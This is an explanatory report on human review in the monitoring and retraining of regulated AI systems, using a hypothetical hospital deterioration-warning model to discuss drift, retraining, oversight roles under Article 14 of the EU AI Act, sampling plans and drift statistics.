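# Human review in the monitoring and retraining of regulated AI systems

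## Background: models that change and the laws that govern them

Human review in the monitoring and retraining of AI systems means that people check how a system performs in use and decide whether and how to change it. Software does most of the measuring, because a busy system produces far more output than anyone can read. People review the system when a measurement needs explaining or a changed version is about to replace the old one. This review also matters legally in regulated fields such as medicine, where the law allows a product onto the market after an assessment of its safety and performance, and a later change can put that assessment in doubt.

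### A model in use

Most of the systems covered in this report contain a trained model. To train it, a developer takes past cases with known outcomes, such as the records of several thousand hospital patients, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its output matches those outcomes as closely as possible. The developer then usually freezes the parameters. After that, the model is a fixed formula, so the same pulse, blood pressure and age will produce the same risk score in five years as they do today. The AI system is the whole product around the model, including the score threshold for an alert and the screen where a nurse sees it.

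A hypothetical model warns nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get seriously worse. Each week it monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 get seriously worse. It raises 120 alerts, at most one per patient, and 40 of them are correct.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

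Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raises an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision, which doctors also call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 120, or one in three. So each week the nurses answer 80 false alarms, and ten patients get worse without an alert. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right about 910 patients in 1,000, while a model that never raised an alert would be right about 950 and miss all 50 who deteriorate.

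All these counts depend on ground truth, the outcome or expert judgement used to check the model's output. On the ward, ground truth is whether the patient deteriorated. The hospital learns that only afterwards, and sometimes only by asking a doctor to read the notes.

The invented figures are close to real ones. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* compared two warning tools in a live hospital deployment. NEWS2, a conventional score based on vital signs, had a precision of 16%. The paper's own statistical model reached 60% at its "red alert" threshold, but NEWS2 caught more of the patients who deteriorated. There is usually a tradeoff like this, because a lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. False alarms add work, disturb patients and reduce the staff's trust in later alerts.

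### Why accuracy falls when nobody touches the model

A model's formula stays fixed while conditions on a hospital ward change. The laboratory may buy a new analyser, a new drug may keep the pulse low in patients who are getting worse, or an epidemic may bring in patients unlike any in the training records. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the right answer.

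Even a harmless reorganisation can lower the model's precision without any change to its parameters. Suppose the hospital starts sending its sickest patients straight to intensive care, so that 25 of the ward's 1,000 patients deteriorate each week instead of 50. If the model still catches 80% of them and raises false alarms for the same share of the other patients as before, it produces 20 right alerts and about 82 wrong ones. Its precision has dropped from one in three to one in five.

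*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* measured the effect by using hospital records to simulate five years of use of a model that predicts which children the hospital will admit. Left unchanged, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The daily error in the model's bed count grew far more, from 2.73 to 10.6, because after 2022 the model increasingly underestimated admissions among the patients with the highest scores.

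A similar simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency triage data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the following six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 of the training years, yet its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Monitoring AUROC alone would have missed this increase, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a model underestimates every patient's risk by the same proportion, its AUROC stays the same but its predicted totals are too low.

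Drift also occurs outside simulations. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration whose precision fell and false positives rose over time. But degradation is not inevitable. Vela and colleagues tested 128 pairings of models and datasets from several fields and found degradation in 91% of them, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this much-quoted figure does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade. The 60%-precision warning model is a small counterexample, since its performance held steady during eight months of informal checks after the planned evaluation ended.

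A model's owner therefore has to find out whether it is drifting, and few developers have planned to do so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release.

### Retraining as remedy and as risk

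The obvious remedy is retraining, which means refitting all or part of the model on new or corrected data. This often works. In the children's emergency department, weekly retraining kept AUROC at 0.838 in 2024, compared with 0.799 without retraining, and cut the bed error that year to 1.78. Monthly retraining did about as well over the whole simulation. In the triage study, retraining every six months raised average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every quarter brought no further gain. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes simulations of sudden shifts such as COVID-19 in which retrained models for predicting sepsis outperformed those that were not retrained.

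The same review notes that each round of retraining needs records with reliable ground-truth labels and a full cycle of validation, which a busy clinic may not have the resources for. Feedback is another problem. On the invented ward, a nurse answers a correct alert, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient never deteriorates. The record now shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would for a false alarm. A model fitted to such records will tend to give the next patient with the same warning signs a lower score. The choice of data may offer some protection. The review cites work on feedback loops in which retraining on the full history proved more robust than small updates on recent data alone.

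Retraining can also be the wrong fix. If a new monitor sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius, someone needs to repair the feed, because retraining would fit the model to the fault. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as an option once someone has looked for the root cause.

A retrained model, even a good one, is a different formula, so tests of the old version do not establish how well the new one performs. The new version might catch 42 of the ward's 50 deteriorating patients instead of 40 and still miss several whom the old version would have caught.

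That last point creates the legal difficulty. A conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets the legal requirements, but it covers only one version of the product, with specific parameters and test data. If the provider freezes the model, the assessment still covers that version, though its performance may no longer match the documentation. Retraining may restore the performance but leave the provider with a product that no assessor has seen. Solving this requires either a new assessment after every change, which would make frequent retraining unworkable, or a rule about which changes the old assessment still covers.

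### The AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It follows the pattern of EU law on lifts, toys and medical devices, under which manufacturers must show that a product meets certain requirements before they sell it, and public authorities police the market afterwards. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from unacceptable, which the Act bans, down to minimal or none. The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems.

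A system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring, education and biometrics. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system that is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. If the ward model is a medical device of a type that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk under Annex I.

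The Act splits duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For the ward model, the provider is a software company and the deployer is a hospital. The provider carries out the conformity assessment, either alone or, where the law requires it, with a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for such work. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently need a notified body. A provider can make the assessment easier by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards organisations. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to such a standard, a product built to it is presumed to meet the matching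 legal requirement.

After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. If a change was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, it is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, having a nurse between the alert and the patient would probably not be enough to take the ward model out of the high-risk class. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that human involvement in a decision does not by itself keep a system out of the class, because human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet. The guidelines were still a draft on 20 November 2026.

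### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and moved the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

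The legislators wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, that they were acting because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late. They still chose fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready by then, and the lawyers at Legal 500 advise companies not to count on another extension. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. That is a fair judgement of the timetable, but some of the smaller provisions matter a good deal for models that change after release.

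The most important one concerns systems already on the market. A high-risk system that a provider has placed on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers the type and model, so if the software company sells the ward model to a single hospital in the spring of 2028, it can go on selling identical copies after 2 August without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends the exemption, and all the new duties then apply, including conformity assessment. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The recital that explains these rules gives no test for when retraining amounts to a significant design change. This creates an awkward incentive, because retraining an ageing model may bring it under the Act, while letting it drift does not. Medical device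 law applies in both cases, but the AI Act's requirements would reach the better-maintained product first.

The amendment also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission had been due to set a binding template for them, but must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to stop applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, devices would have moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Commission can instead introduce rules through the product's own law. The July regulation moved only machinery. Devices stay in Section A, and their providers follow the assessment procedure of device law, which incorporates the AI Act's requirements. Team-NB, the association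 of notified bodies for medical devices, has stressed that this single procedure is unchanged, but it expects that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act, for which they have until 28 January 2028 to apply. Some duplication may still be removed, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit where product law already protects people equally well.

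EU medical device law may change. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee wants to remove requirements that device law and the AI Act both impose, and to allow certain updates without a full repeat of the conformity assessment. None of this is law. The whole Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow. US device law handles updates differently, by letting the FDA authorise a plan for later changes together with the device. Changes covered by the plan then need no new application.

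## Where people act in the monitoring and retraining loop

Monitoring and retraining form a repeating cycle in which people can act at five points. Some designs have a person at all five and others at only one, so the phrase "human in the loop" means little unless the reader knows which points involve a person.

### The loop on the ward

Suppose the hospital buys a laboratory analyser that reads slightly lower than the old one, and the ward model begins to miss patients. The full monitoring and retraining loop has ten steps.

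1. Logging. For every patient the system stores the inputs, the risk score, any alert and the version of the model that produced them. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, include the version numbers so that staff can later compare each output with what happened. Meanwhile a nurse, the user, judges each alert as it arrives.
2. Monitoring. Software calculates weekly figures such as the number of alerts, the average laboratory value and, once outcomes are known, the sensitivity.
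3. Monitoring alert. When a figure crosses a set limit, the software notifies the people who look after the model. (Nurses never see these alerts, which concern the model and not a patient.)
4. Diagnosis. An investigator works out why the figure moved. If the cause is a faulty data feed, a repair ends the matter here.
5. Data collection and labelling. If the model needs retraining, the team gathers recent records and a labeller supplies the right answer for each. On the ward this is a doctor who reads the notes and decides whether the patient deteriorated, or would have done so without treatment.
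6. Retraining. Software fits the model to the new records and produces a candidate version.
7. Testing. Software runs the candidate and the current version on records that neither has seen.
8. Release gate. An approver reads the results and accepts or refuses the candidate.
9. Deployment. The candidate replaces the current version, perhaps on one ward first, and the team keeps the old version for a rollback.
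10. Renewed monitoring. The new version may raise more or fewer alerts than the old one, so the team may have to reset the limits.

The fifth person, the auditor, reviews the records afterwards. They might check whether anyone investigated last month's monitoring alerts, or whether the approver had the test results before signing.

One person can hold several of these roles, and any role can be empty. The ward could have a nurse answering every alert while software retrains the model each month and releases it without human review. Jönsson and colleagues describe this kind of automation, in which drift beyond a threshold starts the retraining and the updated model goes live without human action. Conversely, a committee may approve every new version of a model that forecasts bed numbers, while nobody checks each daily figure.

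### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. On the ward, these people are roughly the nurse, the approver and the labeller. A company with any one of them could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop.

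Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test: what happens if the person does nothing? If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it carries on but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. If nobody could have stopped or changed it, people are out of the loop for that step. A compulsory signature, however routine, still puts the person in the loop. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference between in and on the loop with two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more small step, but at level 6 a reviewer's absence has the same effect as approval.

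The test only works for a named process. The nurse is in the loop for the care that follows an alert, because the model cannot treat anyone, but not for the alert itself, which the software raises without her. Each week, 880 patients trigger no alert, so the model gives her nothing to judge, and ten of them deteriorate. She may still notice those ten on her rounds, as she might have without the model.

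Recruitment software has the same problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which software extracts information from CVs, encodes it, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, while human resources staff make the final decision. The recruiter is in the loop for hiring, but applicants left off the shortlist are rejected without human review unless someone also checks the rejections.

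The other places vary with the design:

- The labeller is in the loop for retraining if the software needs human labels, but has no say in whether the result goes live.
- The investigator is in the loop if a monitoring alert only opens an investigation, and on the loop if it starts a retraining that the investigator may cancel.
- The approver is in the loop if release needs a signature, and on the loop if the candidate goes live after two days unless someone objects.
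- The auditor is at most on the loop, with a delay. Baum and Laux count periodic review as a form of on-the-loop control provided that the reviewer can change how the system behaves in future. An auditor who can only write a report does not meet that condition.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight differently, into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, as when a system designer tracks drift and eventually retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, and the paper's example is a hospital compliance officer who orders a retraining based on patient reports. The user belongs to the real-time layer, the investigator and approver to the systemic layer, and an auditor with real powers to the compliance layer.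 The labeller doesn't clearly fit any layer, because labelling is neither monitoring nor intervention. This is a weakness when the scheme is applied to systems that are retrained, since labels largely determine what the next version learns.

Combining roles requires fewer staff but makes oversight less independent. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician's judgement of which patients are in danger has come to follow the model's output. The clinician can still override an alert, but is no longer a fully separate check. Where the user is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person who reviews the overall figures, or showing the user where their judgement differs from an outside benchmark. In the intensive care example, the independent person would be an investigator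 who does not work with the alerts every day.

### How far Article 14 reaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The table shortens the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and compares each provision with the five places where people act.

| Provision | Requirement | Places it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | User, investigator |
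| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | None in particular |
| 14(3) | The provider builds in oversight measures, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or both | Whichever the provider chooses |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, and can spot anomalies and unexpected performance | User, investigator |
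| 14(4)(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Mainly the user |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | User |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse an output | User |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | User, investigator |
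| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm each remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | User |

The user appears in almost every row and the investigator in three. The labeller and the auditor have no row, though other parts of the Act cover training data and outside checks. The approver is the hardest role to match to a row.

Article 14 does not seem to cover the person who approves a new version of a system. Paragraph 1 concerns oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use", and a candidate version on the provider's test server is not in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable people to do once the deployer has it, but the approver usually works for the provider. The warning about automation bias concerns relying too much on the high-risk system's output. An approver who trusts a favourable test report too readily makes a similar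 mistake, but the report is not an output of that system.

It can also be argued that a decision about versions is a decision about a system in use, because the ward model as a product stays in use while one version replaces another. Baum and Laux's account supports this view. They distinguish the deployer's period of operation from the provider's, which runs from first deployment until the system is withdrawn and includes updates, and they treat triggering a retraining as a delayed form of on-the-loop control. But they state that they are not trying to explain the Act's terms, so their account is a good reason to want oversight of new versions but a weaker reason to think that Article 14 already requires it.

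The narrower reading fits the text better, but Article 14 still limits what an approver can accept, because each released version must itself allow effective oversight. Suppose the ward's candidate version catches more deteriorating patients overall but does worse on those with kidney disease. Nurses who learned the old version's weak points would not know about this one, so the provider could no longer say that the nurses understand the system's limitations, as paragraph 4(a) requires. The approver therefore has to check the instructions and training material as well as the test scores.

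A provider can also bring the approver in through paragraph 3 by naming human approval of each version as an oversight measure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, by setting limits before the agents act, and that this is compatible with the measures in paragraph 4. If that is right, a committee that sets the release thresholds and revises them after each round exercises some oversight even if software applies them. This would still offer little protection against a fault that nobody had thought to set a threshold for.

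Baum and Laux interpret the oversight required by Article 14 as an on-the-loop role. They contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Readers often take that rule to demand a person in the loop, and a person who approves everything without thinking might appear to satisfy it. Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, which such a person does not provide. The contrast is useful, but paragraph 5 does not fit it. There the deployer may not act until two people have confirmed the identification, which is a gate in Baum and Laux's own sense. (Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.)

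The provider designs the system for oversight, and the deployer has to find suitable people to oversee it. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, a law article, examines what happens when a court assigns oversight to the judges who use the system. They are the obvious choice because they already review every output and decide whether to follow it. They have the same double role as the clinician in intensive care.

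### Waiting, reviewing later and sampling

Designers must decide when a person acts as well as where. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts a system's actions into three modes of review. In the first, which suits irreversible actions, the process waits for approval. In the second, which suits reversible actions of moderate risk, the system acts at once and a person reviews the action within a set time. In the third, the system runs by itself and people review a sample large enough to reveal a stated deviation with a stated confidence. Paul and Nandy call the first mode "synchronous", but Baum and Laux use that word for a person who watches live and can step in, so "synchronous" review can mean either that the process waits for approval or that it runs unless someone intervenes.

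On the ward, it makes sense for a new version to wait for human approval before release. Releases happen perhaps once a month and affect every patient, and a day's delay usually does little harm. Rolling back a faulty version would not help a patient it had already missed. Waiting for approval would work badly for patient alerts. If a doctor had to spend ten minutes approving each alert before a nurse saw it, the 120 weekly alerts would take 20 hours of the doctor's time and delay care for the 40 patients who need it.

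Later review suits the alerts that nurses dismiss. A doctor could read them the next day and look for patients whom the nurse should have taken more seriously. If the hospital can spare a doctor for only four hours a week, the doctor can review 24 alerts at ten minutes each. If the nurses dismiss all 80 false alerts, the queue grows by 56 every week and next-day review soon becomes impossible. One of Paul and Nandy's seven oversight criteria compares the reviewers' capacity with the length of the queue.

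By checking a random sample, reviewers can estimate an upper limit on a system's error rate without seeing most of its outputs. If a system makes errors independently at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 2% and 149 outputs, this is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 0.049. A system with an error rate of 2% or more would therefore pass such a check less than 5% of the time, so 149 outputs without an error support a rate below 2% at 95% confidence. This is the smallest sufficient sample, since with 148 outputs the chance is 0.0503. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free outputs needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the error rate.

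| Error rate to rule out | Outputs to check, with no error found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The ward model raises only 120 alerts a week, so checking 149 would take almost nine days even if the hospital reviewed every one. A doctor who can check 24 a week needs more than six weeks. By then the sample mixes alerts from old and new conditions, but the calculation assumes a constant error rate. A fault that began this week and affects 5% of alerts has a 29% chance of not appearing in any of the 24 alerts checked this week.

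The hospital must also decide what counts as an error. Two-thirds of the ward's alerts are false even when the model works as intended, so a 2% limit on false alerts would make no sense. The limit makes sense for faults that should be rare, such as an alert calculated from another patient's blood test. The test is strict, because even a system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 checks without an error. To allow one error, the hospital has to check 236 outputs, and it has to choose that number beforehand, because reviewers who keep extending the sample until it passes will eventually pass a bad system.

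An example from Paul and Nandy shows how easily people misjudge a sample. The operators of a chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day checked 50 of them, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy's software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality at 95% confidence, but they do not report how many it would take. With this many outputs, the strength of a sample depends almost entirely on how many it contains, and very little on the percentage checked. If all 50 answers were free of errors, the operators could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 6%. With 59 error-free answers, they could conclude that it was below 5%. If "deviation" means a rise above an existing error rate, they need a larger sample, because they have to distinguish between two rates. A sampling plan should state whether "deviation" means the error rate itself or a rise in it.

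### Three published designs

Governance-as-Code is the most concrete of the published designs. Paul and Nandy turned the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks, which run before deployment, at the release gate and during use. Each result goes into a record that auditors can search by article of the Act. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, the provider has to declare a number and justify it. The pass mark is either a minimum taken from the state of the art or the provider's documented performance minus a tolerated drop, whichever is higher. For the ward's sensitivity, a minimum of 75%, a documented 80% and a tolerated drop of three points would give a pass mark of 77%. Software can then apply the rule, and an assessor can dispute any of the three inputs.

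The design also sorts changes by how much human attention they need. Some signals trigger an automatic retest within four hours, others add a manual risk review within 48 hours, and a new capability triggers a full reassessment.

They tested the software on two commercial systems, the chatbot, which gave regulated advice and counted as high-risk, and a marketing text generator. They compared its results with a manual audit of each system by lawyers and engineers. The software reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. One finding was that the operators rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without any reassessment. Over three rebuilds, its rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Nobody had retrained the model, so a rule triggered only by retraining would have missed the change.

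The chatbot audit took 18 hours with the software and 72 without. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so it mainly saved time on gathering evidence. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two systems, and Paul and Nandy do not report how many flags proved wrong. Their experiment shows that software can find missing oversight, but they did not test whether a reviewer in any of the three modes catches bad outputs.

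AI Application Operations (AIAppOps) focuses more on organisation. Jönsson and colleagues developed it through workshops, interviews and surveys with a Swedish consortium that included Volvo, the tax agency and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. It assigns work to data engineers, domain experts, lawyers and others. Each system has a business owner, who is responsible for outcomes, and a technical owner, who is responsible for the model's behaviour. At the release gate, the decision is made either by a person, such as a project manager advised by a data scientist, or by software under agreed service levels. A candidate version can first run alongside the current one without affecting anyone, and the team writes down in advance what would cause a rollback.

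The framework uses Microsoft's five-level maturity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. At level 2, software handles the training and people make the releases. At level 3 the releases are automatic, and at level 4 the system retrains continuously. Reading the higher levels as better therefore means treating the removal of the human approver as progress. Jönsson and colleagues, however, generally prefer automatic detection followed by human judgement. They warn that when responses are fully automatic and have no clear owner, it becomes hard to trace who was responsible for a change and why it happened. Their preference seems right for a regulated product, but they base it on the consortium's experience and ran no controlled comparison of the two arrangements.

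*MLOps with Microservices* (Cordeiro Ferreira, Trapmann and van den Heuvel, 2025) describes Ocean Guard, a tool for detecting suspicious behaviour at sea. (MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the engineering practice of running models in production.) The planned system has a label store, pipelines that train models, a registry that tracks versions and a monitoring application. Its human user, called an investigator, looks into ships rather than monitoring alerts, and so is a user in the sense of the five places. The investigator's web application can also send labels to the store, so this person may also be a labeller. The only other actor in the specification is the software that detects anomalies. The specification includes no approver of new versions, although compliance with the AI Act is a design requirement. The paper covers architecture and teamwork and reports no test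 of detection or of human review.

### What the research covers

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) is a literature review of 44 studies, selected from 2,590 database records and further searches, that proposed a working mechanism for responsible AI in production. Accountability and auditability received the most attention, followed by compliance, while human oversight received relatively little. Many of the studies acknowledged that people should review the system, but fewer explained who should do it, how reviewers' decisions would enter the workflow or how to tell whether the review worked.

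The review also counted which stages of a model's life the studies addressed. Across its five themes, the counts add up to 34 for deployment, 30 for monitoring, 23 for training and 1 for data labelling. The labeller is thus the most neglected of the five people, even though a labelling mistake can pass into both the next version of the model and the tests meant to catch such mistakes.

Some of this imbalance probably comes from the search. The search terms included monitoring, drift, audit and logging, but not human oversight or labelling, so studies of oversight or labelling were less likely to turn up. The two screeners also often disagreed about which papers to include at the full-text stage, and settled the conflicts by discussion. Their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact counts deserve little weight, but a gap of 34 to 1 is hard to explain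 by screening alone.

Nirujan and colleagues conclude that designers should use human review selectively, because constant expert review is expensive and tiring, and reviewers disagree about what counts as correct. They leave open which cases should go to a person and who should settle disagreements. The review also cites work by Leest and colleagues in which repeated monitoring alerts that called for no action reduced trust in the monitoring, and some teams ignored it or switched it off.

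One of the reviewed systems, Assess-AI, connects several of the five places. It is a registry run by the American College of Radiology that monitors imaging tools across many healthcare facilities. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares it with the imaging tool's prediction. When the two disagree, clinical administrators at the facility inspect the case and feed their findings back into the monitoring. Because software does most of the labelling, people have far fewer reports to read, but if the language model and the imaging tool make the same mistake, no disagreement appears and nobody inspects the case.

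## Monitoring: what automated checks can detect

Monitoring alerts are easy to misread. Many differences between recent and earlier patients do not affect a model's accuracy, and accuracy can fall without any change that software can detect before patients' outcomes are known.

### Three kinds of change

Drift refers to three kinds of change that need different repairs. Let *x* be the model's inputs about a patient, such as age, pulse and laboratory values, and let *y* be whether the patient deteriorates.

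In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. If a nearby geriatric unit closes, for example, the share of ward patients over 75 might rise from 20% to 35%, although a patient of a given age and condition is no more likely to deteriorate than before.

How often the outcome occurs can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose a winter virus recedes and 25 patients deteriorate each week instead of 50. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes the condition as p_t(*x*|*y*) = p_s(*x*|*y*), where *s* is the period the model learned from and *t* is a later one. In this example, deteriorating patients show the same signs as before, and so do stable patients, but the proportion of each has changed.

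Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, if a new drug keeps the pulse low in deteriorating patients, a pulse of 80 is no longer reassuring, but the model still gives those patients a low risk score.

Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose the model is calibrated, so about 30% of the patients it scores at 30% risk do deteriorate. Bayes' theorem then gives each patient's new odds as the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds of deterioration to the old. When the overall rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, a score of 30% becomes 17%, without any retraining. The correction only works if patients with the same outcome still resemble those in the training records. When a hospital sends its sickest patients straight to intensive care, the deteriorating patients left on the ward look less ill than those the model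 was trained on, so it would probably catch fewer than 80% of them.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) showed that a real change can be harmless, using two public models that read chest X-rays. The models convert each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, which a final layer turns into disease scores. Badea and colleagues made six changes to the list that cancel out in the final layer, so every score stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor tracking the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one tracking five of the scores raised none.

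They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them, adding noise and rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. The study's main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1). Forecasts of the rise in Brier score based on the average change in predicted probabilities had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise every time. Neither internal signal clearly beat that guess. However, an internal signal gave the best forecasts of losses in AUROC, so a hospital has to decide which kind of deterioration it is concerned about before it chooses a monitor. The image changes were artificial, and both models did not meet the study's own minimum accuracy, though two stronger models gave the same basic result.

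Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a similar split in 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average AUROC of a classifier for 14 conditions barely moved during the first wave, while a test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor way to find drift. That is true, but a hospital mainly wants to know whether its tool still works, and the steady AUROC was mildly reassuring about that. It was not stronger evidence because an average over 14 conditions can hide a failure in one, and in their other experiments the figures for single conditions moved more than the averages.

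The opposite case, in which performance falls but input monitors don't detect it, is more dangerous. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor of the 22 inputs gave a reliable signal. The new drug on the ward could cause the same problem. Only 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate each week, so even if the drug lowered the pulse of all 50, the overall distribution of pulses would hardly change.

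### Comparing two periods

Banks have long needed to check a model before the outcomes are in, because a bank may wait a year to learn which borrowers default. Their usual tool is the population stability index, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. An analyst divides an input into groups, records the share of cases in each group during a reference period (*q*) and a recent one (*p*), and adds up one term per group:

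PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

For the ward's rise in patients over 75, the calculation has two terms.

| Age group | Reference share *q* | Recent share *p* | (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.084 |
| 75 or under | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.031 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.115 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a change below 0.1 is very slight, one from 0.1 to 0.2 is minor, and one above 0.2 is significant. Many banks set the threshold for a significant change at 0.25. The ward's change is minor by either threshold, although nurses now look after 150 more patients over 75 each week.

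These limits do not change with sample size. With ten equal groups and 100 patients, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. Splitting a group can also raise the index, but never lowers it.

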